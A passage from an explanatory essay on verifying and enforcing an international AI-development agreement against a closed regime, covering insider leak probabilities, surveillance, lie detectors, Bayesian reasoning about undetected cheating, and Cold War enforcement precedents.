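Following a trained spy once took several teams with vehicles, so only the most capable security services could do it regularly. Mulligan expects cameras and AI to make this much cheaper. If a suspected intelligence officer brushes past a stranger in the street, software could identify the stranger by face and start watching them too. Security services can also keep recordings and search them months later, once they have reason to suspect someone.

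Mulligan also sees limits. Cameras can't show which of the paper cups dropped in a city every day has a memory card glued inside, but a security service can examine every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. The staff of a covert AI project would be suspects from the day they were hired. The regime would only have to monitor a few hundred people, whose homes, phones and families it knows, rather than search a whole population for a spy.

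CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found Chinese military tenders for tools of this kind, including systems that recognise faces and gaits and tools that recover deleted data. It links these partly to efforts to secure military installations. The tenders are requests to buy, so they don't show how well any of the tools work.

AI also makes genuine informants harder to believe. Forgery was a problem before AI. In the 1995 interview, an IAEA official showed Kamel a document supposedly sent to him, and both men agreed it was fake. Convincing false photographs and videos used to require an intelligence agency's help, but Mulligan notes that anyone can now make them with AI. An anonymous whistleblower would find it especially hard to prove a document was real, and the regime could make this worse by sending false reports through the same channel.

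### Why the number of insiders matters

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. The physicist David Robert Grimes modelled this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to test whether very large supposed conspiracies could stay hidden. If each of *N* insiders has a chance *p* of revealing the secret in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

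1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the same expression and counts accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. Over *t* years, the exponent becomes *N* × *t*. In the table, each insider has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking each year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in 1 year | In 10 years | In 30 years |
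|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 59% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3% | 9% |

A programme of 30,000 people would probably leak within months, while one of 300 would have about a three in four chance of staying secret for a decade. AI reduces the number of people a covert project needs by doing work that once needed engineers. Surveillance also helps the regime keep the secret, since cutting each person's chance of talking to a tenth has about the same effect as cutting the staff to a tenth. If the regime did both, a programme that began with 3,000 insiders would be as secure as the table's programme of 30.

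The true yearly chance per person may be far below one in 10,000. The Soviet biological programme had its first defector about 18 years after it expanded. Nobody knows how many people understood its purpose. If 3,000 did, that implies a yearly chance of about one in 54,000 per person, and if 30,000 did, about one in 540,000. A project with 300 insiders would then have a 15% chance of leaking in thirty years at the higher rate, or 2% at the lower. These figures are very rough because they rest on a single defection.

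Only people who know enough to expose the secret count towards *N*. A technician could work at a Soviet fermentation plant for years without knowing it was meant for weapons. An AI agreement would make partial knowledge more useful, because an undeclared data centre is a violation whatever its chips are doing. An electrician who wired the building could report it without knowing anything about the models inside, provided he knew the state had not declared it.

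Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, points out that the simple formula holds only when the number of insiders stays constant. Automating an existing project would not immediately reduce that number, because the engineers who lost their jobs would still know what they had worked on. A project that employed few people from the start would be safer for the regime.

The assumption that insiders act independently is also doubtful. They live under the same police and hear the same propaganda, and one arrest can frighten all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the regime has made everyone completely loyal, and otherwise each person's yearly chance of talking is two in 10,000. The average is still one in 10,000, but the chance that a programme of 30,000 people leaks within ten years falls from near certainty to 50%. For a programme of 300, it falls only from 26% to 23%. Large programmes are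 therefore less likely to leak than the table suggests. A purge or a struggle over the succession could instead lead several people to talk at once, but an entrenched regime would have fewer such crises.

### If the regime never falls

Outsiders got confirmation about Iraq's uranium enrichment only after Iraq had lost a war, about the Krasnoyarsk radar only after the Soviet government had opened up, and about the Sverdlovsk outbreak only after that government had collapsed. An entrenched regime may never provide such confirmation.

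Late confirmation cannot undo a violation, but it shows analysts where they went wrong. Inspections after the 1991 war led British intelligence to conclude that Iraq could have built a nuclear weapon by 1993, two years sooner than it had thought. The Iraq Inquiry found that later British assessments tended to assume the worst about what Iraq could do. The 2003 invasion then revealed that they had overestimated Iraq's capabilities. If a closed state stayed closed, analysts might overestimate or underestimate its hidden chips for decades without finding out.

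Permanence may also make insiders less willing to talk. An official who expects the government to fall might cooperate with foreigners in the hope that its successor will treat him well. He loses that reason if there will be no successor. A permanent regime also has to keep its secrets for longer, and in the table the chance that a 300-person programme will leak rises from 26% over ten years to 59% over thirty. But the extra time makes a leak more likely only if new people keep learning the secret or those who already know it remain able to talk.

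### What foreign intelligence agencies gain from AI

AI also helps outside observers. Anyone can now order commercial satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. A private American research institute used commercial images to identify Natanz as a probable centrifuge plant in 2002, when such work was much harder. Analysts could use AI to check every new industrial building in a country, or to search millions of trade records for unexplained purchases, much as UNSCOM looked for purchases of growth media. This would help most with large sites and foreign purchases.

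An automated project may also be more exposed to cyber-espionage. If AI does most of the research, most of the evidence is on computers, where a foreign agency could steal it without recruiting anyone. Mulligan expects AI to produce more convincing phishing messages and perhaps to find flaws in encryption software. The regime could respond by keeping the project's computers off outside networks. Mulligan writes that only a human source may be able to obtain information on such isolated systems.

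The regime could also hide real information among fakes. Mulligan gives the example of a government that uses AI to generate ten false telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An agency that intercepted one of these calls at random would have only a one in eleven chance of hearing a real one. Someone inside the government might be able to say which calls were real, even without knowing what was said.

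This is one reason Mulligan argues that human sources will become more valuable. He also expects AI to make satellite images and intercepted messages cheap for every country, so an agency's advantage would come mainly from what its rivals could not collect. He compares this to horse betting, where statistical models made early users rich, but once every serious gambler had one, judgement about a particular horse mattered more again.

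The argument is less helpful for verification than for spying. An intelligence agency wants to know more than its rivals, while a party to an agreement needs a good chance of finding violations. Satellite images serve that purpose just as well when other countries have them too. Each human source can become more valuable because there are fewer of them, but Mulligan accepts that the overall value of human intelligence falls, other things being equal, as fewer people have access to secrets. One well-placed source among 300 insiders could be decisive, but an agency would have very few people to recruit, and the regime would be watching all of them.

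### Testing officials with lie detectors

Some researchers hope governments could eventually ask each other's officials about covert projects and check the answers with AI. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda proposes speeding up the development of possible "AI Silver Bullet" technologies, including lie detectors. In the *AI 2040* scenario, lie detectors are one reason governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

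The evidence for such devices is weak. Mulligan cites a 2025 laboratory study in which an AI model told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy by analysing faces, eye movements and head positions, but he expects it would do worse in the field. According to Aftergood (2021), the JASON group, which advises the US government on science, reported in 2008 that technology was far from being able to reliably detect malicious intent from a distance. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) was also sceptical of attempts to use AI to detect lies.

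Even 98% accuracy would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose inspectors question 1,000 officials, five of whom are lying about a hidden data centre, and the device is wrong 2% of the time for liars and truth-tellers alike. It would probably flag all five liars, but also about 20 honest people. The inspectors would have a useful list of people to investigate, but no proof. The regime could also send officials who knew nothing about the project and could honestly deny it, as many Soviet officials could have.

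The regime could also use a lie detector that worked, testing its own engineers every month and removing anyone thinking of talking. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the technology has downsides and wants it developed openly, so that no single government or company can control it. But openness would not stop a closed state from using it on its own people.

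## Would cheating be found in time, and what could others do?

Verification never catches everything, so governments have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has treated an agreement as effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond and offset the threat. By that standard, inspectors can miss minor breaches and be slow to find a serious one, as long as they find it before it does much harm.

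### How much warning is enough

The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that Cold War experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an absolute ability to verify, which nobody could have. They instead asked whether verification was "adequate", and rated their confidence from very low to high.

The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, defined verification as adequate if it made timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. It divided a new missile programme into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and argued that the Soviet Union would have to hide the last four. Even if American intelligence had only a 50% chance of noticing each of those stages, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. Such a programme took at least ten years, so the warning would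 probably come long before the missiles were ready.

That calculation assumes that a state that has hidden one stage is no more likely to succeed in hiding the next. In 1979 the Soviet Union was hiding both research and production of biological weapons behind the same civilian industry, so anyone fooled about one was likely to be fooled about the other. The ten-year warning was the sounder part of the argument.

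Critics thought "adequate" had become an excuse. The Reagan administration preferred "effective" verification, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that nothing had deterred them. Allan Krass, a physicist who studied these debates, regarded adequacy as a political and subjective judgement. In SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, he described how governments used doubts about verification to avoid limits they didn't want. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. His chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. A government that wanted no limit on AI could likewise set a verification standard that no closed state would meet.

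Governments may also want an agreement that they cannot effectively verify. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advised American officials to say so openly if effective verification was not achievable, and noted that the United States could still pursue the agreement if it served the national interest.

With AI there may be far less than ten years' warning. The table uses the same arithmetic as for the chance of a leak, assuming monitors have either a 30% or a 5% chance of noticing a hidden project each year.

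| Time the hidden project needs | Chance of noticing it in time, at 30% a year | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 9% | 1% |
| 2 years | 51% | 10% |
| 10 years | 97% | 40% |

With 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents, a cheater would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in twelve days. The covert project in *AI 2040* would need a little more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The same monitoring is nearly useless against the first and very good against the second, so the parties have to agree on which counts as a significant violation before they can say whether verification is adequate.

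The top row is somewhat too pessimistic, because a state has to obtain the chips and prepare a building before the twelve days begin, and others may notice these preparations. They would get no such warning if the site was already running when the agreement started.

Analysts disagree about how long a lead must be to matter. In an exchange about *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors at the AI Futures Project wrote that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The critic he was answering doubted that even an eight-month lead would necessarily bring dominance in every field. If the author is right, inspectors would have to discover a violation within weeks, and governments would have to agree on a response almost as fast, which they have rarely done. Moscow took more than six years to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal, a delay that was tolerable only because the radar was not yet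 working.

### What years of silence prove

How much monitors can conclude from finding no violation depends on how likely they were to detect one. Satellites would probably have photographed any new Soviet missile complex, so a year of photographs showing none was good evidence that the Soviet Union had not built any. Biological weapons work was much harder to detect, so a year without evidence of it was very weak evidence that there was none.

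Suppose that before any monitoring, others put the chance that a state is cheating at *p*, and that they have a chance *d* of detecting any cheating in a given year. After *n* years in which nobody finds anything, Bayes' rule (the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence) gives a new estimate:

*p*(1 − *d*)^*n* / [*p*(1 − *d*)^*n* + (1 − *p*)]

The table starts from an illustrative estimate of 20%. In the last column, the state keeps getting better at hiding, so the yearly chance of detection, initially 30%, falls by a fifth each year.

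| Quiet years | Estimate if detection is 30% a year | If it is 5% a year | If it starts at 30% and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 4% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 13% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 8% | 5% |

Five years without a detection are strong evidence of honesty if monitoring is good, but barely change the estimated chance of cheating if it is poor. If the state gets better at hiding, as in the last column, the estimate falls mostly in the first few years and never drops below about 4.6%, however long nothing is detected. A closed state could well get better at hiding over decades, as its project came to need fewer chips and people.

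Even the 30% column is too optimistic, because it assumes that each year's chance of detection is independent of earlier failures. Monitors who are looking in the wrong place this year will probably be looking in the wrong place next year too. Suppose there is an even chance that the regime has found a hiding method the monitors cannot detect, and that otherwise they have a 60% chance of detecting any cheating each year. The average chance of detection in the first year is still 30%, but after five years without a detection, the estimated probability that the regime is cheating is 11% instead of 4%, and more such years would barely lower it.

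An honest state may also start cheating later. If the chance of that is 1% a year and the chance of detecting cheating is only 5% a year, the two effects cancel and the estimate stays at about 20% indefinitely. If the chance of detection is 30% a year, the estimate settles at a little over 2%.

Monitoring can also produce false alarms. Suppose an innocent event, such as a factory drawing unusual amounts of power, raises suspicion in one year out of ten, whether or not the state is cheating. An alarm in the first year would raise the estimated chance of cheating from 20% to 48% with good monitoring, or to 27% with poor monitoring. After five quiet years under good monitoring, the same alarm would raise it only from 4% to about 13%. An honest state would have a 65% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in ten years, so the parties should expect to accuse an innocent government at some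 point.

The Mershon Center paper argued that the United States could act before it had proof. Suspicion was enough to justify asking questions, and the paper counted the Soviet reply as part of verification, since an honest government could usually explain itself. A closed regime's reply is less useful, because such a regime may have reasons other than cheating for refusing to explain a building.

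### Iklé's question

If monitors found a hidden data centre, other states would have to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, thought that negotiators had neglected this question. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it also feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

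Iklé pointed out that a violator can plan for the reaction as carefully as it plans the concealment. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on reckless ones, and thought the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Roberts (2001) reviewed the next forty years in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* and found Iraq the clearest example of outsiders failing to keep up the pressure.

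Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures, such as resuming the banned tests, bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement. They deter poorly because a violator gains if it escapes detection and, if caught, ends up no worse off than if nobody had signed. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than before, for example by starting a military build-up that it cannot match. He warned that they require a double sacrifice from the injured country, which has to pay for the weapons and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

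A small calculation shows how large the penalty must be. Let *G* be what the regime gains if nobody discovers the violation in time, and assume that discovery always cancels that gain. Let *d* now be the chance of discovery in time, and *q* the chance that others then really impose a penalty *P*. Cheating does not pay if

*d* × *q* × *P* > (1 − *d*) × *G*

If the chance of discovery, *d*, is 30% and the penalty is certain to follow, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 times the gain. If the regime thinks there is only an even chance that others will impose it, the penalty has to be 4.7 times the gain. With a 5% chance of discovery and the same even chance of enforcement, it has to be 38 times the gain. No realistic sanction would hurt a regime several times as much as permanent dominance would benefit it, so if cheating could bring permanent dominance, threats of punishment cannot make up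 for weak monitoring.

Restoring the balance is also less attractive for AI than for missiles. The honest countries could do it quickly, since 100,000 declared H100-equivalents can reach the draft treaty's limit in about three hours. But then both sides would be training the models the agreement was meant to prevent. Roberts describes a similar problem with biological weapons, where the United States was not going to answer Russian violations by rebuilding an arsenal it had given up in 1969.

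### A regime that can wait

Roberts found few cases in which other countries had restored compliance, except where a change of regime made it possible, as in Russia. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a partial exception, though Moscow admitted the violation only as the Soviet Union was opening up. In 2001 Roberts could still hope that a coup in Iraq or a collapse in North Korea might solve both problems. But it took an invasion to remove Saddam Hussein, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

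An entrenched regime would rule out the solution that had worked best. Sanctions usually put pressure on rulers by angering their people or supporters, and this regime would have AI to watch both. Roberts thought Saddam and North Korea's Kim Jong Il even gained legitimacy at home from confrontation with the outside world.

Nuclear weapons narrow the options further. Mutual assured destruction, the ability of each side to destroy the other even after being attacked, largely ruled out military punishment in the confrontation Iklé was writing about. Two questions fit this case well in a checklist for studying past violations by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group: what the violator could do to fend off or withstand a response, and whether one side cared much more about the outcome. The second question applies because a regime that believed its survival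 depended on AI would care a great deal about the outcome.

Other countries would also have to believe the accusation. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial. By 2001, according to Roberts, many American allies doubted that Washington could provide it. The American "yellow rain" charge had been discredited, and critics never accepted that the Sudanese medicine factory the United States bombed in 1998 was making weapons. Roberts added that some governments found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment. Governments may also feel no danger themselves. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's. An AI violation might unite governments better if they believed the danger was global.

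In the Reagan years, Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that Washington was quibbling over whether the Soviet Union had technically broken each treaty while neglecting the condition of U.S. forces. Under an AI agreement, lawyers could likewise argue over whether a cluster was above 16 H100-equivalents while nobody decided what to do about it.

### From sanctions to air strikes

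Enforcement under MIRI's draft treaty begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those fail, members may disrupt a dangerous project and, as a last resort, destroy the AI infrastructure behind it. A member of the institute's governance team says this could deter cheating either by denial, which stops the project from succeeding, or by punishment, which imposes consequences that outweigh the gains.

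He imagines leaders threatening to destroy other countries' AI infrastructure unless they are allowed to monitor it, even if the owner treats the attack as grounds for war. He calls the resulting pressure to accept better inspections "verification at gunpoint". The threat would apply to countries that refused to join as well as to members that cheated.

Against a nuclear-armed regime, though, this threat could be either a bluff or the start of a nuclear war. Bombing also can't stop the covert project unless the attacker knows where the hidden chips are. Attacking the declared data centres would punish the regime but leave the covert project running.

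MIRI answers that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would regard an attack as self-defence and accept risks they would normally refuse. That seems right about leaders who believe this, but the regime has to be convinced that they do. If the regime shared the fear, it would have little reason to cheat. The difficult case is a regime that thinks it can control the technology and suspects its rivals are exaggerating the danger to hold it back.

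Sabotage might be less likely to start a war. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly corrupting its training runs and go as far as bombing its data centres. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction. MAIM's proponents argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the major powers are already in this situation, with or without a treaty.

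Sabotage suits a huge training campaign at a known site. A covert project on an isolated network is much harder to reach, and the saboteur has to find it first, which is also where inspectors fail. Sabotage also favours closed regimes, which can learn far more about American data centres than Americans can learn about theirs. In MAIM's favour, a saboteur needs to convince only its own leaders that a project is dangerous, not an international body. It can also act in small steps that both sides can pretend not to notice. But with nobody else to convince, an agency can also damage a harmless data centre by mistake, and the victim may not know whether the damage was a warning, an accident or the first move in a war.

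### Throttling trade

Economic pressure could also help get an agreement in the first place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will never agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a deal that binds both countries. The obvious exports to restrict are advanced chips, which are also what a covert project would most need.

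Washington may not be willing to carry out such a threat. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting a fragile trade truce. Iklé predicted almost exactly this response from an injured country, and China would have noticed it.

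One reply is that a government might give up a trade truce over superintelligence even if it would not over spying. Sanctions have also helped before. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, credited them with moving its leaders towards the decisions the United States wanted, though those decisions did not last. Congress's planned ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China shows that American politicians are still willing to restrict trade.

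But that ban may be a poor bargaining tool. A threat works only if the other side can avoid the harm by agreeing, and a president can't easily trade away a restriction that Congress imposes for other reasons. Throttling would also hurt a closed state with its own chip factories less each year, so the threat would weaken over the life of a long agreement.

### Data centres as hostages

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a safeguard that would be in place before anyone cheats. New data centres would be built where the other side could destroy them, so that neither side could keep the extra computing power if the deal collapsed. In one version, China would build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia, where a rival could destroy the machines without attacking the owner's territory. In another, the rival would hold a switch that disabled the chips. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

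This proposal answers Iklé's question better than most. The penalty is already in place, is quick, and doesn't require a coalition. But the side that imposes it would lose its own computers too, because the other side would destroy them in retaliation.

Friedman objects that vulnerability does not necessarily make rivals careful. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first attack, but a data centre on foreign soil cannot survive one, so each side would be tempted to strike, seize or sabotage before the other did. The plan also treats the host countries as convenient locations, although Canada and Mongolia have governments and interests of their own.

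Another critic, in the exchange with the AI Futures Project, pointed out that leaders could use the power to destroy AI chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on these chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips. China might also worry about an unstable American president having this power. A government that accepted the plan would take on a definite danger from its greatest rival to avoid an uncertain danger from AI.

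A further difficulty is that a closed state's hidden chips would survive the exchange, because nobody else could reach them. The more chips it had hidden, the less it would fear losing the rest, so this deterrent would weaken as the state cheated more.

### Acting on a mistake

In the Cold War, radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada could detect incoming missiles, and each side knew that the other could detect them. The same critic argues that nothing comparable exists for AI. The warning would come from a group of experts, who often disagree, concluding that a project had probably become dangerous, and deterrence is much less stable when it depends on that kind of judgment.

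If an alarm comes after five quiet years under good monitoring, there is only about a 13% chance that the state is cheating. A government that destroyed data centres in response would be attacking an innocent country about six times out of seven. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that governments can persuade themselves to go to war over weapons that no longer exist.

Graduated responses would reduce this risk, because each step would require better evidence than the last. The Mershon Center's paper suggested several mild ones, including a warning, a consultation to clear up the ambiguity, a demand that the other side either stop or show that the accusation was wrong, and a threat to break the same limit in return. Inspectors could look for more evidence between steps. But the steps would also cause delay, and a regime that needed only three more months could gain that time by answering questions.

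Plan A says little about this middle ground. In its own example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release, and American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The critic thought governments would refuse to put their economies at each other's mercy without first agreeing on a procedure for settling such disputes. A co-author replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thought openness combined with mutual deterrence was better than having neither. That may be right, but it does not answer the objection that leaders would want the procedure before they signed. The lack of a procedure would be more serious with a closed state, which would have more to explain and less experience of explaining itself.

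### A supervised "shadow" project

Governments might respond more sensibly if they knew how dangerous a hidden project could be, but an agreement that stopped frontier research would make that hard to judge. The supervised shadow project mentioned earlier, in which an international team works with as many chips as a covert one probably has, would give them an estimate. If the team had achieved little after five years, the other parties could take longer to respond to an alarm, but sudden rapid progress would tell them that a delay of even months mattered.

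MIRI's writer has mixed feelings about the idea. Sometimes it seems to him like a penetration test, in which a company has friendly experts try to break into its computers before a criminal does. At other times it seems to him to mean that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". If international supervision made it safe to develop superintelligence, there would be no need to ban it, and he thinks such a project would carry a substantial risk of losing control. But he also dislikes the prospect of knowing nothing about a rival's progress, especially as the uncertainty grows over decades.

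The estimate could be badly out of date if the team assumed too few chips. Suppose it works with 10,000 H100-equivalents while the real project has 100,000, and training methods improve threefold a year. The team would then reach each level of ability about two years after the covert project did. If methods improved tenfold a year, the team would be one year behind. Either delay could be too long if a lead of a few months is decisive.

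A safer version of the project could stop well short of dangerous abilities and measure only how fast training methods were improving. It would reveal less about what a covert project could eventually build, but it could still show whether better methods were making 10,000 hidden chips equivalent to 100,000 using older ones. The results would also need protection, because an official from a closed state who worked on the project could take its discoveries home.

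### Agreeing before the regime is entrenched

MIRI wants an agreement soon, mainly because verification will be harder once AI can do AI research without people. Nobody knows when that will happen. Entrenchment is another reason to hurry. Once AI has secured the regime's hold on power, insiders are less likely to reveal a violation and sanctions are less likely to frighten the people in charge.

Early monitoring also has lasting value. Suppose the starting estimate is again 20%, and inspectors have a 30% yearly chance of detecting a violation for five years, after which the country closes up and the chance falls to 5%. If they find nothing in fifteen years, the estimate that the state has been cheating from the start falls to about 2.5%. It would still be 10% if the country had been closed throughout. Finding nothing in the open years is no evidence about cheating that begins later, but inspectors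 would at least have an initial chip count from when people could still talk to them.

MIRI accepts that governments currently lack the will for such an agreement, and an early one might rely on equipment that does not work well. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement read Plan A as a way to give research on controlling AI time to get ahead before the treaty eventually falls apart. On that reading, a deal that starts too early might end before the years when the world needs it most.

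Early nuclear negotiators also disagreed about whether to perfect verification before disarming. In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its nuclear weapons only once an international control system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first and controls afterwards. In the 1950s a Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the American position to arguing over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass saw some sense in Tsarapkin's view, since two countries that both valued the result would have good reason to work out the details together.

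The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a closed state signs a treaty and the details are never agreed. A compromise would be to agree early on the measures that already work, such as counting chips and visiting declared sites, and to make each later concession depend on further access. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, had stages of that kind, and Moscow rejected it when only the United States had the bomb. A regime that was behind in AI might likewise see a staged agreement as a means of keeping it behind, and one that was ahead might prefer to wait until it no longer needed anyone's consent.
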